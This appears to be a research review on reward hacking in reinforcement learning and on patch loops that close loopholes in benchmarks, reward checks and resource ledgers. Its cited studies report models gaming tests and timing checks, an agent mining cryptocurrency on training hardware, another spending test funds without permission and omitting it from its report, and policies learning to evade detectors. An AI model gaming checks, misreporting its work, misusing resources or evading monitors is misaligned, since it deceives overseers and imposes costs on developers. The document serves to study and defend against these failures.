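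Continual patching has also reduced cheating in public competitions. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, added fixed rules, hardware limits and a language model judge to three live contests in which people and coding agents wrote kernels. The judge's high-confidence findings of hacks became new fixed rules. The share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% of 141,800 to 0.37% of 40,998, which left 152 hacks, few enough for people to review by hand. This compares earlier submissions with later ones, so changes in who entered or what they were working on may explain part of the drop.

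### Costs beyond the clock

Some programs save time by using more memory, which no repair to the clock would reveal. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured both memory and time in programs by seven recent models. Of the correct kernels by GPT-5.5, the fastest model, 28% had higher peak memory use than the reference. The original benchmark ignored memory, so a program could use more of it to run faster without penalty. The models wrote their programs without feedback from the clock, so the figure doesn't show that training shifts resource use into memory. It does suggest that solutions using extra memory are common enough for training to find them quickly.

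Zhang and colleagues also found a program that exploited the test data. The task was to replace negative numbers with zero, but the test inputs contained none. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the shape of the test input and returned the input unchanged, for a reported speedup of 374. The team added hidden tests with inputs that were three times larger, 100 times smaller or negative. They also switched the reference to a faster hardware mode that practitioners normally use. Together, these changes lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were typically slower than the reference.

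The hidden tests check correctness, but kernels are still timed only on the original inputs. A kernel could check the sign of the first number, then return the input unchanged if it is positive and do the full computation if it is negative. It would pass every test and keep most of its false speedup.

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, found similar programs in a search that kept whichever version scored best. Three recent models proposed the changes, and none was told to cheat. The search repeatedly produced winning programs that detected the settings used in the test and ran fast on those, but were slow or wrong on others. Of 53 improvements, 16 did not carry over to settings outside the test, though some of these were harmless or ordinary overfitting. Gallego recommends measuring speed as well as correctness on hidden settings, which would expose the trick that relies on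 the first number's sign.

### A patch loop run by three agents

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated the patch loop and tested the result after successive rounds. In each round, a hacker, a language model instructed to cheat, has up to three attempts to get a high score without doing the task. If it succeeds, a fixer edits the check to block the exploit. The loop keeps the edit only if a solver then passes the new check honestly. If all three attempts fail, the loop marks the task as robust and stops.

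The experiment used the 100 single-operation tasks of KernelBench, with Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. All 100 tasks use the same check, so a patch for one can protect the others. Fixers put general repairs into a shared pool for use in other tasks. The pool collected 171 changes from 45 tasks. The final check for the first task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from the first task itself. For most of the run, the hacker could read the check's code, which an agent in training normally can't do. This access was meant to let a weak model find exploits that would otherwise need a stronger one.

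To measure progress, Zhong and colleagues asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to attack the first task. The model received a description of one of 15 published exploits in each of 133 hinted attacks, and had to find its own in 49 unhinted attacks. The researchers generated the attacks once and scored the same programs against each version of the check. An attack succeeded if it passed the check with a reported speedup of at least 12. They also collected 49 honest solutions.

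| Iteration | Hinted attack success | Unhinted attack success | Honest solutions accepted | Honest solutions accepted before relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 76% | 98% | – |
| 2 | 17% | 2% | 98% | – |
| 5 | 41% | 61% | 98% | 0% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| 11 | 0% | 0% | 98% | 94% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 98% | 0% |

The first four columns describe the check after Zhong and colleagues had relaxed two defences that blocked honest programs. Before that change, the check at iteration 5 let through only 5% of hinted attacks and no unhinted ones, but it also rejected every honest solution. Relaxing the two defences let many of the old attacks back in, which explains the jump at iteration 5. The jump doesn't reflect attackers moving to a new loophole, since the attacks never changed. By iteration 8, the other defences were enough without the rules that had been removed.

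The loop's own hacker was still finding new exploits after 14 iterations, counting those in which tasks only copied patches from the pool. The loop had therefore not converged in the first sense, that developers find no new loopholes, although every attack in the outside test had failed since iteration 8. One exploit found a copy of the reference program in memory and gave it pointless extra work before each timed run, for a reported speedup of 93,862. Hackers that could read the check succeeded with this trick twice, but none of the 49 attempts without access to the check found it.

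### False convergence

Zhong and colleagues also ran the loop with a weaker search, in which they hid the check from the hacker, removed the shared pool, or did both. The table shows the share of hinted and unhinted attacks that still worked after each version of the loop finished. Claude Opus 4.7 is a second strong attacker from a different developer.

| Hacker can read the check | Shared pool | Declared robust | Gemini 3.1 Pro, hinted / unhinted | Claude Opus 4.7, hinted / unhinted |
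|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 62% / 76% | 44% / 61% |
| No | No | Iteration 2 | 52% / 20% | 44% / 61% |
| No | Yes | Iteration 5 | 6% / 0% | 2% / 6% |
| Yes | No | Iteration 8 | 2% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Yes | Yes | Not within 14 iterations | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The weakest version stopped at iteration 2 because its hacker had failed three times in a row. Half of the hinted attacks and a fifth of the unhinted ones still worked for Gemini, and the patches gave no protection against Claude. A developer who saw only that the loop had stopped would have concluded that two rounds were enough. In this experiment, the versions that took longest to stop removed the most loopholes.

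The stopping rule makes such errors likely. If a hacker succeeds in 30% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it fails three times in a row 34% of the time. The loop would then have an 88% chance of stopping within five rounds, even if the hacker's success rate never fell below 30%. In the real loop, the hacker could read summaries of its failures before trying again, which should make three failures in a row less common. More attempts per round would also help, but not against exploits the hacker cannot find.

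### Varied tasks and rejected honest work

The loop was less successful on Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, each with its own tests. Across 77 tasks, the success rate of unhinted attacks fell from 39% to 17%, and that of hinted attacks from 50% to 39%. On 92% of the tasks, at least one of eight hinted attacks still worked. People had devised all eight attacks, most of which replaced or tampered with a system program that the tests use. The most successful attack left a background process that waited for the test script to appear and then overwrote it. It worked in 87% of attempts before the patches and 73% after.

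When the hacker couldn't read the tests, patching may even have made hinted attacks easier. Their success rate rose from 52% to 56%, which could be chance, but it rose from 43% to 51% after a language model judge excluded attempts that solved the task honestly. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this hacker never tried to replace system programs, so its fixer left that route open while adding scripts that such attacks could hijack. If they are right, the patches added new places to attack.

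Some loopholes can't be closed by changing a test. One task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so no test there can detect whether the agent did the extra work. Similarly, a ledger can't reliably track a resource if using it leaves no trace the developer can observe.

The patches also made honest attempts fail more often. On the Terminal Bench tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate when working honestly fell from 76% before hardening to 65% after. In one task, the agent had to repair a program that fits a statistical model. The fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation, which caught agents that faked success but also rejected valid solutions that used a slightly different objective.

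This problem was much worse in the KernelBench run, which lacked a good solver. To save effort, Zhong and colleagues used a fixed reference solution there instead of a language model. That solution never used PyTorch's standard method for loading custom kernels, so it kept passing after a fixer had blocked the method for everyone. At iteration 11, a fixer happened to test an ordinary solution, noticed the problem and narrowed the block. The check then accepted 94% of Gemini's honest solutions but only 22% of Claude's. Over the next two rounds, the stricter version came back from the shared pool of patches, and acceptance fell back to zero.

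To reduce wrongful rejections, Zhong and colleagues showed the fixer a legitimate program that had failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. Acceptance rose to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Claude, and from iteration 8 on, these changes let no attack in the test set through. A developer who measured only attack success would have seen 0% before and after the changes and had no reason to check whether legitimate programs were being rejected.

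### What carries over to other ledgers

As with KernelBench's check, one repair to a resource ledger can protect many tasks, because developers usually apply the same prices and meters to all of them. But an agent with a command line has far more ways to use resources than a kernel has to distort its measured run time, so the weaker results on Terminal Bench are probably a better guide to how completely repeated patching could cover those ways.

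The 0% success rate also excludes smaller exploits, because an attack had to report a speedup of at least 12 to count. A loophole that made a program look twice as fast would not have counted, but training would reward it, and a ledger that misses half of an agent's processor time would be a serious failure. With no successes in only 49 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 6% at 95% confidence. An exploit that worked in even 1% of rollouts would turn up about 80 times in each training step of 8,192 rollouts.

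Training would also change the attacks. Zhong and colleagues could reuse the same programs because their outside attackers never saw whether an attempt had passed. An agent in training doesn't see the check either, but each successful exploit raises its reward and becomes more common. Hardening a check before training, as Xiaomi does when it screens its environments, removes loopholes that a prompted hacker can find, but doesn't test for those that thousands of rewarded attempts would find. Zhong and colleagues expect a hacker from the same generation of models as the trained agent to be able to use much the same tricks, and recommend updating the hacker regularly. Their experiments didn't include a trained agent, so they don't show how much this would help.

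The experiments are also poor evidence about how similar one exploit is to the next. After a failed attempt, the hacker was told in its prompt that a small change of technique might be enough to avoid detection, which may explain any similarity between its exploits.

Run time is an unusually easy resource to recheck. A developer who doubts a kernel's speed can time it again on a different GPU of the same type, as Li and colleagues did with any speedup above 3. A developer can't easily recheck an agent's use of a colleague's time or a free web service, because running the agent again uses more of the resource and the agent may take a different route.

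## Loopholes patched while training goes on

The attacks on KernelBench's check came from models with fixed weights. A few teams have patched loopholes while a policy was learning, and their results varied widely. In one case new exploits were still appearing after 100 iterations, while in another hacking almost disappeared. None of these teams was patching resource accounting, so their work provides evidence about how a policy responds to patches, but little about how well meters can track resource use.

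### Rules that grow as a model trains

The longest of these loops appears in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, which introduces SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. The policy, a 30-billion-parameter model, reads a set of regulations, a scoring scheme and a list of patches, then writes a plan for scoring well, without being asked to look for loopholes. A second language model works out the plan's actions, their consequences and the points they earn. Whenever a plan succeeds by exploiting a loophole, the second model also writes a rule against it, which is added to the list of patches for the next iteration.

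Thirty-two of the systems are real regulations with the amendments that later closed their loopholes removed. The airline ticket system gives a traveller a point for every dollar saved. One of the policy's plans used "hidden-city" tickets, where a passenger books a cheaper flight with a layover at their real destination and ends the trip there. The plan included taking only hand luggage, since checked bags would travel on to the final stop, and not linking a frequent flyer account to the booking. This one plan used loopholes that nine of the ten later amendments address.

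A plan that violates a patch gets no reward. Any valid plan gets 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 for its rank among the valid plans in its group of six. Because the reward depends on how scores compare rather than how large they are, training reinforces the best plan in a group even if the patches have made all of them nearly worthless.

The researchers extended training from 10 to 100 iterations on five of the real rule systems.

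| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Iteration with the best score | Real amendments matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |

The best score came within the first 12 iterations in three systems and around the middle of the run in the other two. New loopholes kept accumulating through all 100 iterations, so the loop did not converge in the sense of running out of them, although later exploits earned less than the early ones. The counts, such as the 64 loopholes in drug patents, probably overstate the number of separate flaws, because many patches blocked only the visible form of an exploit and left its mechanism usable.

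The patches in the drug-patent run show roughly the order in which exploits appeared. US law once let a brand-name manufacturer stack several 30-month delays on a cheaper competitor by filing patent lawsuits. The first patch stopped the stacking, as Congress did in 2003. The next ones limited payments to competitors for staying off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenges in 2013. Later patches dealt with minor reformulations that extend a monopoly, which Congress has so far only proposed to restrict. The policy's initial training data probably covered all of this, so the run is better evidence that a policy switches to another exploit when a loophole closes than that it invents new ones.

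### Stronger penalties and weaker training

SocioHack tests what training adds by comparing it with searches that never change the model's weights. Each search could write 60 plans per rule system. The measure was recall, the share of the real amendments whose loopholes a search rediscovered.

| Search | Recall after the first exploit | Final recall |
|---|---|---|
| One batch of plans, no patches | 33.75% | 53.75% |
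| Repeated prompting with the growing list of patches | 31.87% | 42.81% |
| Reinforcement learning with the growing list of patches | 44.37% | 61.25% |

An untrained model that read the patches rediscovered less than one that never saw them, so a list of forbidden exploits apparently did not help it think of others. The trained policy read the same kind of list and finished 18 points ahead of repeated prompting, but it already led by 12.5 points at the first exploit, before the loop had patched anything. Only about a third of the lead arose after patching began, so training improved the search for replacements by less than the full 18 points.

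Training's lead also disappears in the 40 invented rule systems. In the 20 set in realistic institutions, training reached 52.0% and an evolutionary search without training reached 52.4%. In the 20 set in fictional worlds, training reached 52.1% and the single batch reached 60.6%. The researchers attribute this to each system having its weakness concentrated in one planted loophole, which leaves a policy little else to exploit.

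They then multiplied the penalties in the scoring schemes by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful exploit but hardly changed recall, and at 20 times the normal size the policy still rediscovered most of the historical loopholes. One would expect this of exploits that comply with the rules. In a system about social media, for instance, a plan loses 10 points if the platform removes its content and 100 if it suspends the account, so a plan that provokes neither loses nothing at any multiple. The ranking also makes the test less sensitive, because a larger penalty changes the reward only if it changes which plan scores higher. A developer whose rewards depend on the size of a charge might see more effect.

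The team tried to restrain training itself on three systems, where recall averaged 0.70 without any restraint. The most effective measure was lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, which made sampling less random and cut average recall to 0.57, or from about 21 of 30 real amendments to 17. Raising the temperature to 1.5 increased recall to 0.80. A penalty on drift from the starting model left recall between 0.67 and 0.73, with no trend as the penalty grew 500-fold.

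These null results are weaker evidence about optimization strength than they seem. The policy in these runs received only ten updates of six plans each, so it can't have moved far, and a drift penalty had little drift to limit. Recall also counts a loophole the same whether the policy used it once or in every plan, so it would miss the benefit of a drift penalty that reduced the share of exploits without preventing their discovery.

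The simulation follows its own rules reasonably well. The language model that matched exploits to amendments agreed with people on 93 of 100 pairs, and human annotators accepted 89.8% of the interpretations that turned a plan into actions. It is less certain that the simulation's patches resemble those a developer would make. Each patch is a sentence that a language model wrote about the latest exploit, whereas a regulator or an engineer with more time might have closed several exploits at once.

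### Loopholes in a product that people use

Cursor ran into patch loops while training its coding agent on real users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the reactions it uses, such as whether an edit stays in the code or the user sends a dissatisfied reply. Collecting reactions, updating the model and releasing it takes about five hours per cycle. The two loopholes mentioned earlier, broken tool calls and needless questions, come from this system.

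The agent could avoid penalties by making broken calls until Cursor stopped discarding them and counted them as failures. Suppose the reward is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. On a task where the agent succeeds 30% of the time, an attempt with valid calls gets −0.4 on average, while a discarded call gets 0. Breaking the call is therefore better whenever the chance of success is below one half. A discarded example provides no training signal, so the broken calls probably spread indirectly. Each counted failure made the valid calls that led to it less likely, and some of the lost probability went to broken calls.

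The same thing could happen to a resource ledger. If an attempt exhausts the machine's memory and crashes the program that measures resource use, a developer may discard the incomplete record. Attempts that crash this program would then become more common on tasks the agent usually fails.

The needless questions spread because part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, and the reward function did not make each further question less attractive than the one before. The agent's editing rate began to fall steeply. Cursor's monitoring showed the drop, and Cursor changed the reward function until the rate stabilised. Cursor does not link this behaviour to the repair of the first loophole.

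Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make hacking easier to catch, because a person who wants working code will object where a simulated test would not, and each exploit then becomes a bug report. This holds for loopholes that users notice, such as when an agent keeps asking questions. But a user would have no reason to complain about extra processor time on a machine that somebody else pays for, and it might even shorten the wait.

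Cursor observed Composer 2 writing long reasoning in code comments. This is the closest thing in its reports to a shift between resource channels, but the company has not stated the cause. The length penalty may have caused it, but commented code may also have succeeded more often, or a reward for coding style may have favoured comments. Training two copies of the model, one with the penalty on thinking tokens and one without, would help to separate these explanations.

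The loop continued with the company's next model, whose workarounds took more skill. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. In some of them, it had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program. As the model improved, it found subtler ways to recover the missing code. Once it worked out the format of a leftover cache file and read a deleted function's signature from it. Another time it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an interface. Cursor found both workarounds with monitoring agents.

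In a separate audit, Cursor tested finished models on a public coding benchmark, then retested them with the projects' version history sealed and internet access restricted. Composer 2.5's score fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Another company's model, Claude Opus 4.8, fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, so looking up answers is not unique to models trained by Cursor. Whatever loopholes Cursor had closed in its own tasks, Composer 2.5 still scored higher when it could look up answers.

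### Screening before training and auditing during it

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the electronics company Xiaomi on its largest language models, describes a cycle of patching that did end. Many of its tasks ask an agent to repair a bug in a public software project whose maintainers have already published a fix. In early experiments, the agent often fetched that fix. It could install a newer release and read the source, download a single file, copy the whole project, or look through the discussion of the bug. These methods are closely related, so blocking one command would have left the others available.

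Xiaomi instead cut off network access to the published fixes, deleted later versions from each project's history and removed build files and caches that could reveal the answer. A "hack agent" then searched the cleaned environments, starting from the exploits seen in early experiments. It found many exploits that the cleanup had missed and that had never appeared in training. Engineers closed these and reran the agent, which repeatedly found more, until it could not find a successful exploit in any environment.

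Some hacking continued in the subsequent training run. Xiaomi audited attempts throughout and used a grading agent to compare attempts at the same task. When the grader confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked or external answer, it set the reward to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts for both models in the family. With 1,568 tasks per step and 16 attempts at each, 2% would be about 500 attempts per step. The policy under training still found loopholes even though the screening had converged, in the sense that one agent found no new ones.

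That 2% also counts only what the grader could confirm. In a comparison on coding tasks, policies trained without the grader increasingly wrote code that suppressed error messages, loosened validation or changed settings specific to the tests. Cleaning up the environment cannot remove these options, because they are part of the solution the agent submits. Among solutions that pass the tests, the grader shifts reward from worse ones to better ones, and policies trained with it tended to write patches that were smaller and easier to maintain.

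Xiaomi combined the screening, the audits and the zero rewards with examples of corrected hacks in earlier training, so the low rate can't be credited to any one of these measures.

### Repairs that arrive before the habit

The most direct test of patching during training comes from Lu, Mao and colleagues at Tencent (2026). For *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, they built 256 programming tasks in eight families, each with its own weakness, such as editable tests or readable answer files. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 160 steps of 256 rollouts each. They counted a rollout as a hack if it passed the task's tests but failed a separate correctness check not used in training.

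Without any defence, there was little hacking for the first 50 steps. Hacking then rose steeply, passed the team's threshold for onset at step 72, and reached 66% of rollouts over the last ten steps. A drift penalty delayed onset to step 83, but hacking ended just as high.

In the repair runs, detectors checked the program's actions for signs of cheating, such as changing a test or reading a data file. A rollout that triggered a detector kept its reward, so that training would not immediately favor disguising the exploit. Meanwhile, a larger model proposed a repair to the task. The system accepted the repair only if the task description and scored tests were intact, the exploit failed when rerun, and known good solutions still passed. These conditions guard against repairs that block honest programs, as happened in the KernelBench loop. The detectors raised 448 false alarms in the two main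 repair runs, and the conditions rejected every resulting repair.

The team varied when repairs took place and whether the system copied them to other tasks with similar weaknesses. The team then tested each trained model on 120 new, unrepaired tasks.

| Repairs | Training tasks repaired | Average hacking in training | Hacking on unrepaired new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.9% | 83.0% |
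| Before training, one task at a time | 9 | 37.2% | 84.7% |
| Before training, copied to similar tasks | 192 | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| During training, one task at a time | 81 | 0.30% | 0.2% |
| During training, copied to similar tasks | 256 | 0.06% | 0.0% |

Repairing tasks one at a time before training achieved nothing, because the starting model could expose weaknesses in only nine of them. But copying six direct repairs to 186 more tasks left only two families open, and the policy hardly learned to exploit those either.

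Repairing one task at a time during training worked well, although it left 175 of the 256 tasks exploitable. Training visits each task about ten times, so a repair after the first exploit prevents most of the rewards the policy could have collected there. The exploit never became common enough to spread to the other tasks. As the last column shows, the policy barely used exploits even on tasks where they still worked. This is the strongest evidence in this section that a patch loop can converge, in the sense that the policy stops favouring loopholes. With eight attempts at each of the new tasks, the model with copied repairs solved 46.7% of them, compared with 21.7% for the undefended model.

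Repairs that took effect 20 or 50 steps late still kept average hacking below 0.4%, because they arrived before the steep rise. Their timing relative to that rise mattered more than their speed. Lu and colleagues also started repairs on a model that was already hacking in 88.3% of its training rollouts. That rate fell to zero within two steps, but after 80 steps the model still hacked in 85.7% of its attempts at new tasks whose loopholes had not been repaired.

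A developer watching only the training tasks would have seen success in both cases, partly because an exploit counts as a hack only if it passes the tests. Once a repair blocks the exploit, attempts to use it fail and are no longer counted, however often the policy makes them. These attempts may persist because training discourages them only in groups where another attempt at the task succeeds. If every attempt in a group fails, all of them earn zero and the group doesn't change the policy. The rescued model solved only about a tenth of the new tasks per attempt, so many of its training groups may have contained only failures.

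Loopholes without a shared structure were harder to eliminate. The team built 32 more tasks with secure files and tests but only two or three test cases each. One task was to find the largest value of a function, and the answer for both sample inputs happened to be 1. The policy learned to return 1 for every number of the same form, which is wrong for 15. To catch such solutions, the system generated five new inputs and checked whether programs that had passed gave different outputs. Over 60 steps it added tests 88 times, almost three times per task, and hacking fell from 22.3% to 2.1%.

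These results come from a small model, with weaknesses that the researchers had planted and detectors suited to them. The 160 steps contained 40,960 rollouts in total, fewer than Xiaomi uses in two steps. By the earlier arithmetic on rare channels, a larger run could find exploits that this one had almost no chance of sampling.

### Why some of the loops ended

The teams measured different things. SocioHack counted each new exploit once, Xiaomi stopped when one agent found nothing, and Lu and colleagues measured how often the policy hacked. But this doesn't fully explain why their results differ. If the long SocioHack runs used six plans per iteration like the shorter ones, they produced 219 loopholes from 3,000 plans, a rate of about 7%, even after dozens of patches.

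Another difference is how much reward the policy could earn honestly. In the coding tasks, a correct solution receives full marks, so it beats any exploit that has stopped working. SocioHack has no equivalent of full marks. Some plan always ranks first in its group, and training reinforces it whether it gains 10,000 points or ten. A cost ledger falls between the two because an agent that has mastered its task can still gain by lowering its charges. Dividing by each group's standard deviation magnifies tiny savings, much as SocioHack's ranking does, so omitting the division gives the policy less incentive to pursue loopholes that save very little.

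The patches also differed in what they changed. SocioHack added sentences to a prompt, and a later plan could comply with those sentences and still use the exploit. Xiaomi removed the files and connections that the exploits needed. Cursor's fix for broken calls changed how it scored an event it already recorded, so there was no written rule to get around by rewording.

Finally, the successful loops depended on catching exploits early. Rewriting a test or reading an answer file leaves a trace that a detector can check, and a falling rate of edits is visible on a chart. Uncharged resource use leaves no entry in the ledger, so a developer needs some other measurement to notice it. In the Tencent runs, developers had about 70 steps in which to act. A developer who first learns of an uncharged channel from the next cloud bill may get a result closer to that of the rescue run, in which the repair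 stops the waste in training but the policy still uses the channel wherever it remains open.

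## Why the channels that survive are harder to detect

The Stanford researchers who maintain KernelBench found that the exploits appearing after their patches were often harder to detect than the old ones. This can happen for three reasons, which people often confuse. First, developers patch the channels they notice, so the ones that stay open are those they missed. Second, penalising detected use trains a policy to use channels in ways that the detector is worse at recognising. Third, an agent may deliberately hide what it is doing, which is the only one of the three that requires intent.

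### Patching leaves what developers miss

Suppose a developer has a fixed chance q of noticing a particular channel in each round of the patch loop, and closes every channel they notice. The chance that the channel survives n rounds is

(1 − q)^n

The table follows 300 open channels, 100 at each of three values of q.

| Chance of discovery per round | Chance of surviving 20 rounds | Open at the start | Expected to remain open |
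|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about one in a million | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 100 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 82% | 100 | 82 |

The developer can expect to find 61 channels in the first round and two in the 21st, a 97% drop, while the number of open channels has fallen by only 69%. The average open channel's chance of discovery per round has fallen from 20% to 2%, even though no channel has changed and the policy hasn't learned anything. Another 20 rounds would still leave about 68 channels open.

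In practice q varies. When a patch moves the policy's behaviour into a surviving channel, rollouts use that channel more often, which gives the developer more chances to notice it if its use leaves a trace in something the developer looks at. q also depends on how the developer searches. A channel that people reading transcripts would almost never notice may be obvious on an electricity bill.

### Cryptocurrency mining on training hardware

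*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an incident during the training of ROME, a coding agent from a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred across several runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was running tools and code. The team concluded that the agent had diverted graphics processors to mining, which raised the cost of training. The agent had not been told to mine in any task, and no task required it.

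The first warning came from a firewall and, in the team's words, "not from training curves". Those curves had little chance of showing the problem because the reward didn't depend on how much processor time the agent used. In ROME's reinforcement learning, an attempt earned a positive reward only if it passed all its unit tests. The team's platform could report the resource consumption of every sandbox (the closed environment in which an agent works), but the firewall detected the mining first, through its network traffic. If the agent had wasted the same processors on a computation that sent nothing out, the firewall would not have detected it.

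The cause of the mining is much less certain than how it was discovered. The team calls it an instrumental side effect of tool use under reinforcement learning, but doesn't show that mining increased the reward, and a reward for passing unit tests would not directly reinforce it. The case is therefore evidence that training metrics can miss a large use of resources that the accounting leaves out, but not that a policy learned a loophole.

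It is unclear which model was responsible. Commenters on *the first confirmed instance of an llm going rogue*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the incident appears in the part of the paper about collecting training data, so it could have involved one of the stronger models that produced examples for ROME. They also quoted a follow-up attributed to Alibaba, which said that a model investigating abnormal processor use had simulated a miner inside an isolated sandbox, with no effect outside it. That conflicts with the paper, which reports real mining and activity beyond the intended sandbox. A commenter on *sfv's shortform*, another LessWrong thread, suggested that the agent might have installed malicious software without choosing to mine. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, the team later tightened the model's restrictions and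 changed its training, but neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to questions.

None of these explanations requires the agent to have hidden anything. The paper and the follow-up both credit security monitoring with the discovery, so the case best fits the simplest one, that developers miss what their usual tools don't record.

### Penalties can train away visible use

If a developer subtracts reward whenever a detector flags a loophole, the policy also learns from the detector's mistakes. Suppose honest work earns 1.0, and an agent can use one loophole in two ways. The agent starts with a 0.01 probability of using the obvious way, which the detector catches 90% of the time, and a 0.0001 probability of using the less obvious way, which the detector catches 10% of the time. Each way earns 1.5, or 0 if it is caught and the developer penalises detected use. The earlier formula for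 the optimum, where a smaller b means stronger optimization, gives these results.

| b | Penalty for detected use | Attempts that use the loophole | Attempts that the detector flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | No | 99.6% | 89% |
| 0.05 | Yes | 10% | 1% |
| 0.02 | No | >99.9% | 89% |
| 0.02 | Yes | >99.9% | 10% |

At b = 0.05, the penalty cuts loophole use to a tenth, but the detector's figures make the improvement look much larger. At b = 0.02, the penalty only replaces the obvious method with the less obvious one, yet the share of attempts flagged still falls from 89% to 10%, even though the calculation does not assume that the agent wants to hide.

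A detector that caught each way only half the time would do better. Each would then earn 0.75 on average, less than honest work, and loophole use would become negligible at either value of b. So when training penalises what a detector finds, it can matter more that the detector has no weak spots than that it catches most of the initial loophole use.

Training experiments support this. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a known loophole, and repeated each experiment ten times. When they simply penalised whatever a realistic detector flagged, most runs still ended in hacking. They also built artificial detectors by flipping some of the correct labels at random, so that the errors had no pattern for the policy to exploit. Those with 70% or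 90% accuracy did as well as or better than realistic detectors that had been at least as accurate before training.

The policies trained against one kind of detector first favoured hacks that it already recognised poorly. They changed in ways that made the detector itself less reliable only after hacking was common. Stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed more hacking but carried a greater risk of teaching evasion. The model wrote no reasoning before its answers, so none of this depended on a written plan to deceive. But in two other settings, medical questions and biographies, Wong and colleagues used these findings to design better interventions, some of which kept hacking at its level before training.

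Repeated review can have a similar effect without any training. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) told agents to evade review and let them retry after each rejection. More exploits passed with retries, and agents evaded review in 40.5% of cases when they received detailed feedback, against 20.3% when they learned only that they had been rejected. Repetition alone could explain most of the lower figure, since about 4% of the remaining cases passed in each round, and five independent tries at 4% would give a total of 18%. The detailed feedback combined the reviewers' decision and reasons with a history of earlier attempts, so the experiment doesn't show which of these helped. It also doesn't show how often agents would evade review without being told to.

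Nobody has run these experiments on a resource ledger, but the same pressure would exist there if the developer charged only for the background processes that a scanner recognised. Developers can avoid some of this pressure by using a detector to find loopholes but not to set rewards, as the Tencent team did. The policy then gets no direct benefit from avoiding the detector, although any loophole the detector misses stays open.

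### Deliberate concealment

An agent is deliberately concealing what it does if it expects a person to object or an automatic check to flag it, and acts to prevent discovery. A policy that has only learned which actions go unpenalised may behave the same way, so the best evidence of deliberate concealment usually comes from the agent's reasoning.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found such evidence in an incident where OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests. Some agents wrote explicitly about misleading the automated scorer. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the scorer rather than people. They did so to pass a test, which is a different goal from avoiding a charge for resources.

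A case closer to resource accounting is harder to interpret. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a research agent spent test cryptocurrency without authorisation and left the spending out of its report. The agent may have wanted to hide the spending, or it may have written an incomplete report. Knowing whether it also tends to leave out authorised spending would help distinguish these explanations.

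A developer can partly separate the three causes with stored rollouts. Reviewers would carefully check random samples from early and late in training to estimate what share of each channel's use the detector had caught. If that share stayed the same for every channel and only the mix of channels changed, patching had probably removed the visible channels. If the share fell within a single channel, the policy had changed how it used that channel. To look for concealment, the developer could tell the agent about a new monitor that had never affected its reward and see whether its behaviour changed. A change wouldn't prove concealment, since the policy might have learned to behave differently whenever a prompt mentions monitoring.

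### Whether harder to detect means less harmful

If large channels are easier to find than small ones, patching can make total uncharged use negligible long before every channel is closed. Suppose the 300 channels in the survival example use resources in proportion to their chance of discovery, at 500, 100 or 10 units each. Together they use 61,000 units at the start and about 2,000 after 20 rounds, a 97% drop, although nearly a third of the channels are still open. Patching has then nearly converged if convergence means negligible uncharged use, even though the developer is still finding about two channels per round.

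Some evidence supports this pattern. Scores peaked early in three of the five long SocioHack runs, although new loopholes kept appearing. Huang and colleagues found something similar when they gave agents permission to cheat. Reviewers who saw only the submitted code and the reported score missed 6.5% of 505 confirmed exploits, but just 0.4% of those with the top rating for effectiveness. The exploits they missed tended to resemble ordinary work.

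A larger leak is easier to find if the developer measures total use. Suppose processor time varies by about 20% between rollouts for reasons unrelated to leaks. A leak that adds 1% is invisible in any one rollout, but the average over 10,000 rollouts has a standard error of 0.2%, so the leak would stand out against a reliable baseline. Measuring totals can therefore limit how much use stays hidden, even if nobody knows which channel is responsible.

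This does not hold for a large resource that nobody meters, of which a stolen password is an extreme case. Suppose one of the channels with a 0.01 chance of discovery uses 50,000 units instead of 10. It still has an 82% chance of surviving 20 rounds, and if it does, it accounts for about 96% of the remaining waste.

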